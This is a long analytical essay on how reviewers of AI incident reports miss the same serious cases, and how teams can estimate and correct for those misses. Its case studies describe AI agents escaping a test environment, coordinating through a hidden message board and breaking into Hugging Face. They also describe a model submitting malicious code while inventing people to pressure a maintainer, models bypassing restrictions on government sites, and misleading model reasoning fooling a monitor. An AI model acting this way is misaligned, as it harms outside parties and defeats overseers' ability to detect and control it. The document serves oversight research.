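Suppose 1,000 serious reports arrive. Of these, 800 are easy, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing them. The other 200 are hard, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of missing them. The average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 20%. The chance that both reviewers miss a report is

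0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.002 + 0.128 = 13%

The square of the average is 4%, and the variance supplies the other 9 percentage points.

The first reviewer misses 40 easy reports and 160 hard ones. The second reviewer catches 38 of those easy reports but only 32 of the hard ones. Because most of the missed reports are hard, the second reviewer catches only 70 of the 200, or 35%, even though they would catch 80% of serious reports in general.

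Adding more reviewers from the same pool helps little. With five reviewers, all five would miss the same 6.6% of serious reports, compared with 0.03% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three would miss 18.5%, which is only slightly better than one reviewer.

This example is deliberately extreme. In the fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues, difficulty varied between prints, but not nearly enough to make a second examiner useless. No one has measured how much difficulty varies between AI incident reports. Doing so would require many reviewers to label the same serious cases.

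### What makes a report hard for everyone

The difficulty in the formula depends on the event, the reviewers, and the file they have. A gas engineer might easily catch a report that every reviewer at one company misses.

Reviewers miss the same cases partly because they share training and rules. Littlewood and colleagues describe work on railway signalling software, in which engineers translate track plans into computer-readable labels. The engineers made mistakes both when they wrote labels and when they independently checked a colleague's. In a follow-up experiment, 27 computer science students looked for planted faults by reading the code. On average, they missed 70% of the faults that involved train routes and 33% of the others. Another 36 students, who had learned to test the running program instead, missed 29% of the route faults and 55% of the others. Both groups had the same basic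 instruction in signalling, so the method they learned probably determined which faults they found hard.

Triage rules can also lead reviewers to miss the same cases. If a company tells every reviewer to look for duplicates first and close them, Ruth, Imran and anyone else it hires may all mistake the gas report for a copy of the burst-pipe complaint and close it.

Reviewers also miss the same cases because they all see the reporter's framing. If a tenant complains that the agent was unhelpful and mentions the smell of gas in her last line, most people will read her report as a customer-service complaint. The problem is worse when the reporter is an AI system describing its own actions, as Anthropic found after the July break-ins. A later test showed that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the most serious of those incidents because it accepted the model's mistaken account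 of its situation. Human and automated reviewers can therefore miss the same case if both rely on the same account.

Missing evidence is harder to fix. If the agent's logs no longer exist, neither Ruth nor her colleagues can establish what information the agent had about the gas. For a report that everyone would miss, m is 100% and ten reviewers do no better than one, so the money for extra reviewers would be better spent on keeping logs.

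Reviewers also compare each report with the incidents they already know. A security specialist looks for an intruder, and a safety specialist may look for harmful text. Neither is likely to recognise an AI agent that breaks rules nobody thought to write down. After its own incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that AI agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories.

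### Shared errors among AI reviewers

AI models learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar methods to train them, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 that answered another 12,032. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

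Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose the same ones. The 60% also can't be converted into a joint miss rate. When reviewers only decide whether to escalate, two who are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, as one would expect. The more worrying result is that more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company. A team that replaces two mediocre AI reviewers with two excellent ones will miss fewer cases, but both reviewers may miss a larger share of the cases that remain.

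Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

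All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, mistakes also became more alike as ability rose. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its ability. For red-team findings, the result is a reason not to rely on a judge closely related to the system under test. If both have learned the same false claim about a medicine, the judge may label a dangerous answer harmless.

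### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured joint errors directly. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Kohli estimates that independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a triage team to treat a unanimous AI panel as proof.

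Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The result describes how much information the panel's average contains. It doesn't mean that any two judges would catch as many errors as all nine.

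Some of the 51 unanimous errors may be disputes about definitions. About half of the wrong answers on those pairs were "contradiction", so the models may have understood the word more broadly than the people did. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Newer models are more accurate, and their errors seem to overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

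That correlation can be calculated from the terms in the formula for joint misses. For two reviewers from the same pool, it is the variance of m divided by the product of the average miss rate and one minus that rate. In the invented example with 1,000 serious reports, this is 0.09 / (0.2 × 0.8), which is also 0.56. The misses in that example are therefore about as correlated as the errors that Hossain and colleagues measured among three of the best models available. When one of those models was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent.

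On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, but the three models were right only 71% of the time. High accuracy on general questions evidently doesn't guarantee high accuracy on questions about harm.

Errors in the answer key could account for part of this overlap. If a reference label is wrong, three good judges will all disagree with it and appear to share an error. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge were right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, the judges' apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had little effect, but they tested ten weaker models, which made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels hardly mattered. The true correlation among the three strong models may therefore be lower than 0.56, though it is unlikely to be near zero.

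### Whether mixing reviewers helps

Using AI reviewers from different companies does little to prevent them from making the same errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models.

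Changing the instructions doesn't help much either. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' output more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.1 and 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

Combining strong and weak models makes a bigger difference. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, and much of their independence came from mistakes on cases that the leading models got right. The mixed panel's majority vote was correct in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone. On the safety data the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

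If a team escalates whatever any reviewer flags, five weak models would also produce many false alarms. Before adding a weak model for its independence, a team should consider how many of the strong reviewer's misses it catches and how many false alarms it adds.

Statistical weighting can't recover information that the panel doesn't have. In Kohli's test, the Dawid-Skene method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on the main dataset (70.7% against 72.0%), probably because the judges' errors weren't independent. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

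AI models may be better paired with people than with other models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which is about twice the figure for the nine models. That comparison favours people, however, because the correct answer was whatever most people had chosen, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

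Kohli leaves open whether panels that combine people and models would do better. The best evidence so far is the abstract-screening study by Figalová and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 was much better at finding relevant papers the lead author had missed than ones it had missed itself. This is encouraging, but missing a relevant psychology paper is a different kind of mistake from misjudging an AI incident.

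A difference in method may matter more than whether the second reviewer is a person or a model. For two different kinds of reviewer, Littlewood and colleagues replace the variance with a covariance:

chance that both miss = (first kind's average miss rate × second kind's) + covariance of their difficulties

Unlike variance, covariance can be negative. If the reports that one kind of reviewer finds hard are easy for the other, the pair can do better than it would if the two reviewers' errors were independent.

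In the railway experiment, a single code reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a single tester missed 48.3%. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two code readers would both miss 24.4%, while a reader and a tester would both miss 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent. A code reader was therefore better paired with a tester than with a second code reader, even though testers missed more faults on their own. The experiment used students and only 16 planted faults. Mixing the methods helped in both programs, but the rate of shared misses fell below the rate expected under independence in only one.

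The same arithmetic applies to the 1,000 serious reports. The table compares three possible partners for the original reviewer, who misses 5% of easy reports and 80% of hard ones.

| Second reviewer | Misses easy reports | Misses hard reports | Misses overall | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same pool | 5% | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Equally fallible on everything | 30% | 30% | 30% | 6% |
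| Specialist in the hard reports | 50% | 20% | 44% | 5.2% |

The specialist missed 44% of serious reports but is still the best second reviewer of the three. A company that hired second reviewers for their overall accuracy would choose the worst of the three for that role.

In AI triage, two reviewers could use different methods. One could read the report while the other starts from the system's logs without seeing the reporter's account. Alternatively, one could be asked whether the report describes an incident, and the other to identify the worst explanation of the facts. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement on AI incidents.

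### OpenAI's triage before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had seen parts of the problem several times before the intrusion.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
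| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a shared internal service, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 and 6 | After heavy agent activity had knocked out the service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked credentials, restricted access and brought up a rebuilt version |

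OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and the intrusion at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after another internal alert.

The May and June episodes may have been different kinds of failure, though Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* groups them together as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On June 27 someone made a triage decision that was too lenient, but in May there may have been no triage. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. The technical report, however, attributes the observation to one internal team, and it isn't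 clear whether that team told anyone with the authority to stop a run.

Expectations probably influenced the on-call responder on June 27. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the test seemed to explain the signs of hacking. A second responder with the same briefing might easily have accepted that explanation too.

The July response suffered because responders lacked evidence that the company already had. The June responders had identified the message board, but OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or how significant the agents' communication was. Responders sensibly addressed the weaknesses they had found in the service, but the agents still tended to look for ways around their restrictions.

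The people involved looked at a changing situation on different dates and saw different evidence, and OpenAI doesn't establish how much each group knew about the earlier observations. This wasn't an experiment in which several reviewers judged one case, so nobody can calculate a joint miss rate from it. The July responders also caught a real compromise and closed off one way out, so counting their work simply as another miss would be wrong.

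Hindsight makes the early signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but it doesn't say how many similar alerts proved harmless. If on-call staff had correctly dismissed hundreds of alerts from hacking tests that month, the June 27 decision would look ordinary. Resuming the tests on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that the service separating the agents from the internet had been under hostile control.

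Some people at OpenAI also seem to have seen the general risk in advance. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who had told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible, and no new security measures followed. This warning weakens any claim that the need for closer monitoring became visible only afterwards, although it doesn't show that the responders on June 27 should have recognised that particular alert.

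The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later linked OpenAI's agents to still earlier activity, the suspicious use of two Hugging Face accounts as early as May 13. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity went beyond the company's description. They found no sign that it had led to a breach. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching this activity could have prevented the July intrusion, which is plausible but impossible to check.

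Outsiders can't fully check the earlier triage either. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but their investigation covered only July 7 to 13 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The account of what staff saw and decided in May, June and early July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

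OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish conclusively, within 30 minutes of receiving it, that the alert is a false alarm. This should help when reviewers are unsure. It would help less in a case like June 27, when responders had an explanation that seemed good enough and might have called the alert a false alarm well within that time.

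Another planned change addresses that weakness more directly. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, staff would have had to escalate the message board in May, whether or not anyone thought it was dangerous.

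## Estimating what every reviewer missed

A team can estimate, but not count, the serious reports that every reviewer dismissed. It can compare what two reviewers found, reread a random sample of the dismissals, or plant serious cases in the queue and see how many the reviewers catch. Each method can give a badly wrong estimate, and none covers reports that never reached a reviewer.

### Capture-recapture

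Reviewers A and B each flagged 50 of 1,000 reports, with 20 flags in common. Suppose someone has since confirmed that all their flags were correct. The only number still unknown in the table of serious reports is how many both reviewers missed.

| Serious reports | B flagged | B did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **A flagged** | 20 | 30 |
| **A did not flag** | 30 | ? |

B caught 20 of the 50 serious reports that A found, or 40%. If B is equally good at catching the ones A missed, then B's 50 flags are 40% of all the serious reports:

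estimated total = (A's correct flags × B's correct flags) / shared flags = (50 × 50) / 20 = 125

A and B found 80 different reports between them, so both missed about 45. This estimate is rough because they shared only 20 flags. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 92 to 153, which would put the number both missed between about 12 and 73.

Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. Frederick Lincoln estimated the number of North American ducks this way in 1930. In *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates and the Extent of Registration*, Chandra Sekar and Deming (1949) compared official registers near Calcutta with a house-to-house survey to estimate how many births and deaths neither had recorded. Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992) brought the method to software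 inspection in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*, with engineers reviewing a design for faults.

The formula requires both reviewers to have read the same reports and the team to know when they flagged the same event. If the team failed to match five of the 20 shared flags, the estimate would rise from 125 to 167. False alarms also inflate it. If 15 of the 30 reports that each reviewer flagged alone were harmless, the estimated total would fall to about 61, and the number both missed from 45 to 11. Someone therefore has to check the flags before using the formula.

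Independence is harder to check. It requires B to be as likely to catch a report that A missed as one that A caught, which is not the case when both tend to miss the same kinds of reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 serious reports, 200 were hard for everyone, each reviewer caught 800, and both missed the same 130. Both caught 730 of the same reports, so the formula gives a total of 877. They found 870 between them, so the team would conclude that they had missed about seven reports instead of 130.

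Reports that nobody could recognise don't affect the calculation. If the queue held another 50 of them, A and B's estimate would still be 125.

The abstract-screening study by Figalová and colleagues allows a check of capture-recapture on real data, because the researchers eventually confirmed 316 relevant papers. Six of these were missed by both the lead author and the student assistants. Capture-recapture would have estimated 11, which is close enough to be useful. Forty were missed by both of two GPT-5.4 runs. If the second run caught as many papers as the first, the formula would have estimated about one.

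The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one reviewer is good at the reports the other finds hard, because they then flag few of the same reports. But most triage teams hire similar people, give them the same rules and show them the same files, so they should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

Chandra Sekar and Deming suggested a partial remedy of dividing the cases into similar groups and making a separate estimate for each. In the example of 1,000 serious reports, this would give estimates of 800 easy reports and 200 hard ones, which are both correct. However, the team would need to know which of the reports it had found were hard, and the estimate for the hard ones would be based on only eight reports that both reviewers flagged. Adding a third reviewer lets statisticians model some of the overlap between pairs of reviewers, but they still have to assume something about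 the reports that all three missed.

The same reasoning works with two lists of bugs in place of two reviewers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude models searched old versions of four software projects for a set of known bugs and found 316 others. The projects' maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them (60%). If the models' and maintainers' lists were independent, the maintainers would know about roughly 60% of all such bugs. The true share is probably lower, because obvious bugs are likely to be on both lists and the models' training data may have included some of the bugs the maintainers knew about.

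### Rereading a sample of the dismissals

A random sample of dismissed reports avoids the assumption that two reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose a team has dismissed 10,000 reports, and an expert carefully rereads 300 of them and finds nothing serious. If 1% of the dismissals were serious, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

A rate near 1% is therefore still just about plausible, which would mean around 100 serious reports among the 10,000. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) popularised the shortcut that when a sample of n contains no cases, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n.

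Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many serious reports the team caught. If it escalated 70 serious reports and dismissed another 100, it caught only 41% of them. Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to search millions of documents for evidence. They sample the documents that the software rejected and call the share of relevant ones the elusion rate. Even when this rate is low, the rejected pile is usually so large that it can contain more relevant documents than the lawyers found.

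A tighter limit takes much more reading. To rule out more than about ten serious reports among the 10,000 with the same confidence, the expert would have to reread about 2,600 and find no serious ones. At the 12 minutes per case that STAR's annotators needed, this would take about 520 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every serious report in the sample. If the expert catches only 70% of them, the limit rises from about 100 to about 140. If the expert misses the same kinds of report as the original reviewers, a larger sample won't help. The expert should therefore have something the first reviewers lacked, such as the system's logs, a conversation with whoever sent the report, or knowledge of what happened afterwards. Waiting before rereading the sample also helps, because a dismissed report is much easier to classify if, for example, it has led to a lawsuit six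 months later.

A team can take more of its sample from the dismissals that look risky, as long as it calculates the result separately for each group. Suppose it rereads 200 of the 1,000 riskiest dismissals and finds two serious reports, then rereads 200 of the other 9,000 and finds none. The best estimate for the risky group is ten serious reports. The larger group could still contain about 130, so most of the uncertainty is about the dismissals that looked less risky.

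### Planting known cases

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed inserting deliberate faults into a program to see how many of them testers found. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A triage team could plant 20 serious reports in its queue without telling the reviewers which they were. If the reviewers flagged 16, their estimated sensitivity would be 80%. If they also found 40 real serious reports, the team would estimate that the queue held 40 / 0.8, or 50, and that the reviewers had missed ten. With only 20 planted reports, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 56% to 94%.

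The estimate is right only if the planted cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones, and they are usually easier. Whoever writes them knows why they are serious and tends to include the detail that shows it. The reviewers in the 1,000-report example caught 95% of easy serious reports and 20% of hard ones, or 80% overall. If all the planted cases were easy, the team would estimate that a reviewer had missed 42 serious reports, not the true 200.

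Testing reviewers on real past incidents can overstate their sensitivity, because the team knows only about the incidents that somebody caught. In the same example, 95% of the reports that one reviewer catches are easy. A second reviewer tested on those reports would score 91%, but their true sensitivity is 80%.

Anthropic's software tests show how much a hint can raise the number of bugs a model finds. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule that the program was supposed to follow. Help Net Security reports that the model's code review found 11 of the bugs when it had to work out the rule for itself and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule. Another method, in which the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct, went from eight to all 21. A planted triage case gives the reviewer the same kind of help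 if it reads "the agent ignored a gas leak" instead of reproducing the tenant's original message, which mentions the smell of gas in the last line.

AI reviewers may also remember the test cases. Anthropic asked nine models about the 21 bugs without showing them the code, and mixed in some invented bugs to catch false claims of recall. Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed after that. Claude Mythos 5.2 found ten of the 12 bugs that at least one model had recognised, and five of the other nine. The recognised bugs may also have been easier, because Claude Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the 21, found four of those 12 but only one of the nine. Either way, well-known cases from the AI Incident Database would make a poor test of a recent model.

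Invented cases avoid the memory problem and can cover failures that haven't happened yet. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI tests its monitoring systems on both recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

A team that plants cases should keep a list of them so that nobody reports one to a regulator or includes it in the published counts. It should also plant only a few, because serious reports are rare and reviewers who expect one in every batch will probably read more carefully than usual.

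### Anthropic's incomplete first search

Anthropic began looking for real break-ins by its models on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It identified three incidents the next day. Anthropic reported that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, and that four of the six had attacked the same company.

The search was fast partly because the company used an AI agent. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that the agent had missed the set containing the fourth incident.

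This was a gap in coverage, not a reviewer error. None of the three methods would have exposed it if Anthropic had applied them to the 141,006 runs, because that set was itself incomplete. Two reviewers would both have read it, a random sample would have come from it, and planted cases would have gone into it. To find such a gap, a company has to compare the set with a separate record of what it ran, such as the bills for its test machines. Anthropic seems to have found this one by accident while preparing the files for METR.

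Capture-recapture would have been falsely reassuring, because the two searches didn't cover the same transcripts and Anthropic already knew about the earlier incidents when it ran the later search. The first search found three incidents, and the later one found the same three plus one more. The formula therefore gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none were missed.

Some incidents happen outside a developer's own tests. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic's September account of its four incidents excludes this one, so four undercounts the times Claude attacked real targets during testing.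 In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

Companies may also know about an incident and not disclose it, and better triage can't correct a public count for that. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, agents from OpenAI hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

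### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from model training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan found web addresses or other signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed only those and found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

The search found all four incidents, but its sensitivity could be as low as about 40% by the usual 95% standard. A search with a 40% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would find all four 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026).

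The number of incidents that could remain hidden depends heavily on the search's true sensitivity. If there were five other incidents, a search with 40% sensitivity would miss all five about 8% of the time. At 90% sensitivity, the chance of missing both of just two other incidents would be only 1%.

Even the 40% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the four incidents are typical of any others in the transcripts. Anthropic knew about all four before the wider search began. They all came from hacking tests that the same outside partner built and that were open to the internet by mistake. Each run lasted hours and presumably left many web addresses for the first scan to pick up. An agent that did something harmful with a single request in an ordinary coding task would be harder to find, and the four incidents don't show whether the search could find one.

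A random sample of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't settle the question either, because there are about 472 million of them. If reviewers read 300,000 and found nothing, there could still be up to about 4,700 serious transcripts in the rest. To bring that limit down to 100, they would have to read about 14 million. For events this rare, a second search using different evidence would help more. Network logs, for example, could show which test machines had connected to outside addresses, whatever the transcripts contained. Anthropic conceded in July that it and its partner could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

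Known incidents are still useful for finding out why a reviewer fails. Anthropic tested a monitor on the first three incidents and found that it would have flagged two. It would probably have missed the other, where it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the model's misleading written reasoning. It would probably also have missed one of the two it caught if the model hadn't noticed the harm it had done and written about it. Three incidents are too few for the score to have much statistical value, but the experiment identified a weakness that Anthropic can fix.

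That weakness matters for the wider search because Claude was the reviewer there too. Claude found the incident that the monitor would have missed, so the misleading reasoning evidently didn't fool it in that case, but such reasoning might have fooled it in a transcript nobody already knew about.

METR may be able to provide an independent answer. Its agreement with Anthropic, signed by September 9, gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December, METR seems not to have published findings on the four incidents. Its November 5 report on Anthropic was about how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the hacking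 incidents. If METR does publish findings on the incidents, the most useful result for this purpose would be the number of serious cases its search found among transcripts that Anthropic's search had passed over.

### The cases below the threshold

A month after reporting that the wider search had found nothing else as severe, Anthropic disclosed more incidents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company's models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions on some public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic had discovered the cases in late September and considered them less severe than some of its earlier incidents.

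The two announcements are consistent. In September Anthropic ruled out further cases "of similar or worse severity", but there could have been any number of lesser ones. The Business Times dates the false homicide tip to July 18, nearly two months before that announcement. The wider search may have covered the tip and judged it less severe than the break-ins, overlooked it, or never included the transcript. The September result is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to estimate how many lesser incidents there were. A reviewer looking for break-ins would have little reason to flag a form that a model submitted through a public web page.

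The right threshold depends on what the search is for. On the day of the October disclosure, Trump administration officials said they were requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by a security incident involving their models. A search limited to incidents as bad as a break-in could find every one of them and still miss people the company has to notify.

A low enough threshold can make the count far larger. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which the two companies' models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays the report, explains that the total includes both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, and that some cases came from tests designed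 to provoke bad behaviour. Most weren't known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic's figure of four and the Axios figure could both be accurate, since they cover different companies and settings and use very different thresholds.

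## How triage errors change the safety record

Most readers of a safety record see only its totals, such as the number of serious incidents in a year. Triage errors seldom cancel out in these totals. Serious reports are rare, so a reviewer who wrongly marks even a small share of the other reports as serious can add more false cases to the count than real ones.

### A falling count with no change in harm

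Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports in a year and 200 are serious. Its reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. The reviewer flags 140 of the serious reports and 294 (3%) of the other 9,800. The company publishes a count of 434 serious reports, more than twice the true number.

The next year, the company receives another 10,000 reports, and 200 are again serious. It has clarified its rules, and specificity has risen to 99%. The reviewer still flags 140 serious reports but only 98 of the others, so the count falls 45%, to 238. The company might credit its new safety measures for the drop, although only the labelling has changed.

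The third row of the table shows what would happen if the number of serious reports had doubled in the second year.

| | Truly serious | Serious reports flagged | False alarms | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, specificity 97% | 200 | 140 | 294 | 434 |
| Second year, specificity 99% | 200 | 140 | 98 | 238 |
| Second year, if harm had doubled | 400 | 280 | 96 | 376 |

Even then, the published count would have fallen by 13%.

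A total can also be close to correct because false alarms offset missed reports. With a specificity of 99.4%, the reviewer would raise 59 false alarms and miss 60 serious reports. The count would be 199, close to the true 200, but 59 of those reports would be harmless.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team that knows its reviewer's error rates can work back from the published count to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

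true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first year the reviewer flagged 4.34% of reports, which gives

(0.0434 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0134 / 0.67 = 0.02

The second year gives 0.0138 / 0.69, which is also 0.02. Both results match the true rate of 2%, or 200 reports.

The numerator subtracts the 3% of reports that the reviewer would flag if none were serious. The denominator is the rate at which the reviewer flags serious reports minus the rate at which they flag the rest. If the two rates are equal, the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

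When serious reports are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. The table shows what the team would conclude from the same 434 flags if it assumed different values.

| Specificity the team assumes | Estimated serious reports |
|---|---|
| 95% | −102 |
| 96% | 52 |
| 97% (the true value) | 200 |
| 98% | 344 |
| 99% | 484 |

A team that gets a negative number of incidents can at least tell that something is wrong. The estimates of 52 and 344 look plausible, but each comes from an error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity. Errors in the assumed sensitivity change the estimate less here. Assuming 60% or 80% instead of 70% would give 235 or 174 incidents.

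Few teams could measure specificity precisely enough to estimate the number of serious reports well. If a team tested its reviewer on 500 harmless reports and counted 15 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would be about 95% to 98%. The queue could then contain anywhere from zero to about 370 serious reports. Even with 5,000 harmless test reports, half the size of the whole queue, the range would be about 130 to 270.

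The team can avoid most of this problem by having someone carefully reread the 434 flagged reports. That removes the false alarms and leaves 140 confirmed cases. Dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimated total of 140 / 0.70, or 200 serious cases, with no need to know the specificity. If the team had estimated sensitivity from 100 known serious cases, of which the reviewer caught 70, uncertainty about the sensitivity alone would put the total between about 180 and 230.

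Neither method works if the error rates come from cases unlike those in the queue. A reviewer who did well on last year's chatbot complaints may do badly on this year's reports about agents. Estimated sensitivity is also likely to be too high when the test cases are incidents that somebody has already caught, so the corrected total will usually be too low. The corrected total also doesn't identify the 60 serious reports that the reviewer dismissed, so someone has to read the dismissals to find them.

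### Two equally vulnerable systems

Attack success rates have the same weakness. If a judge's errors differ from one AI system to another, two equally vulnerable systems will get different scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rate is 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

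The judge's error rates follow from those figures. The table applies them to 1,000 attacks on each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 500 | 500 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Successes the judge catches | 380 | 450 |
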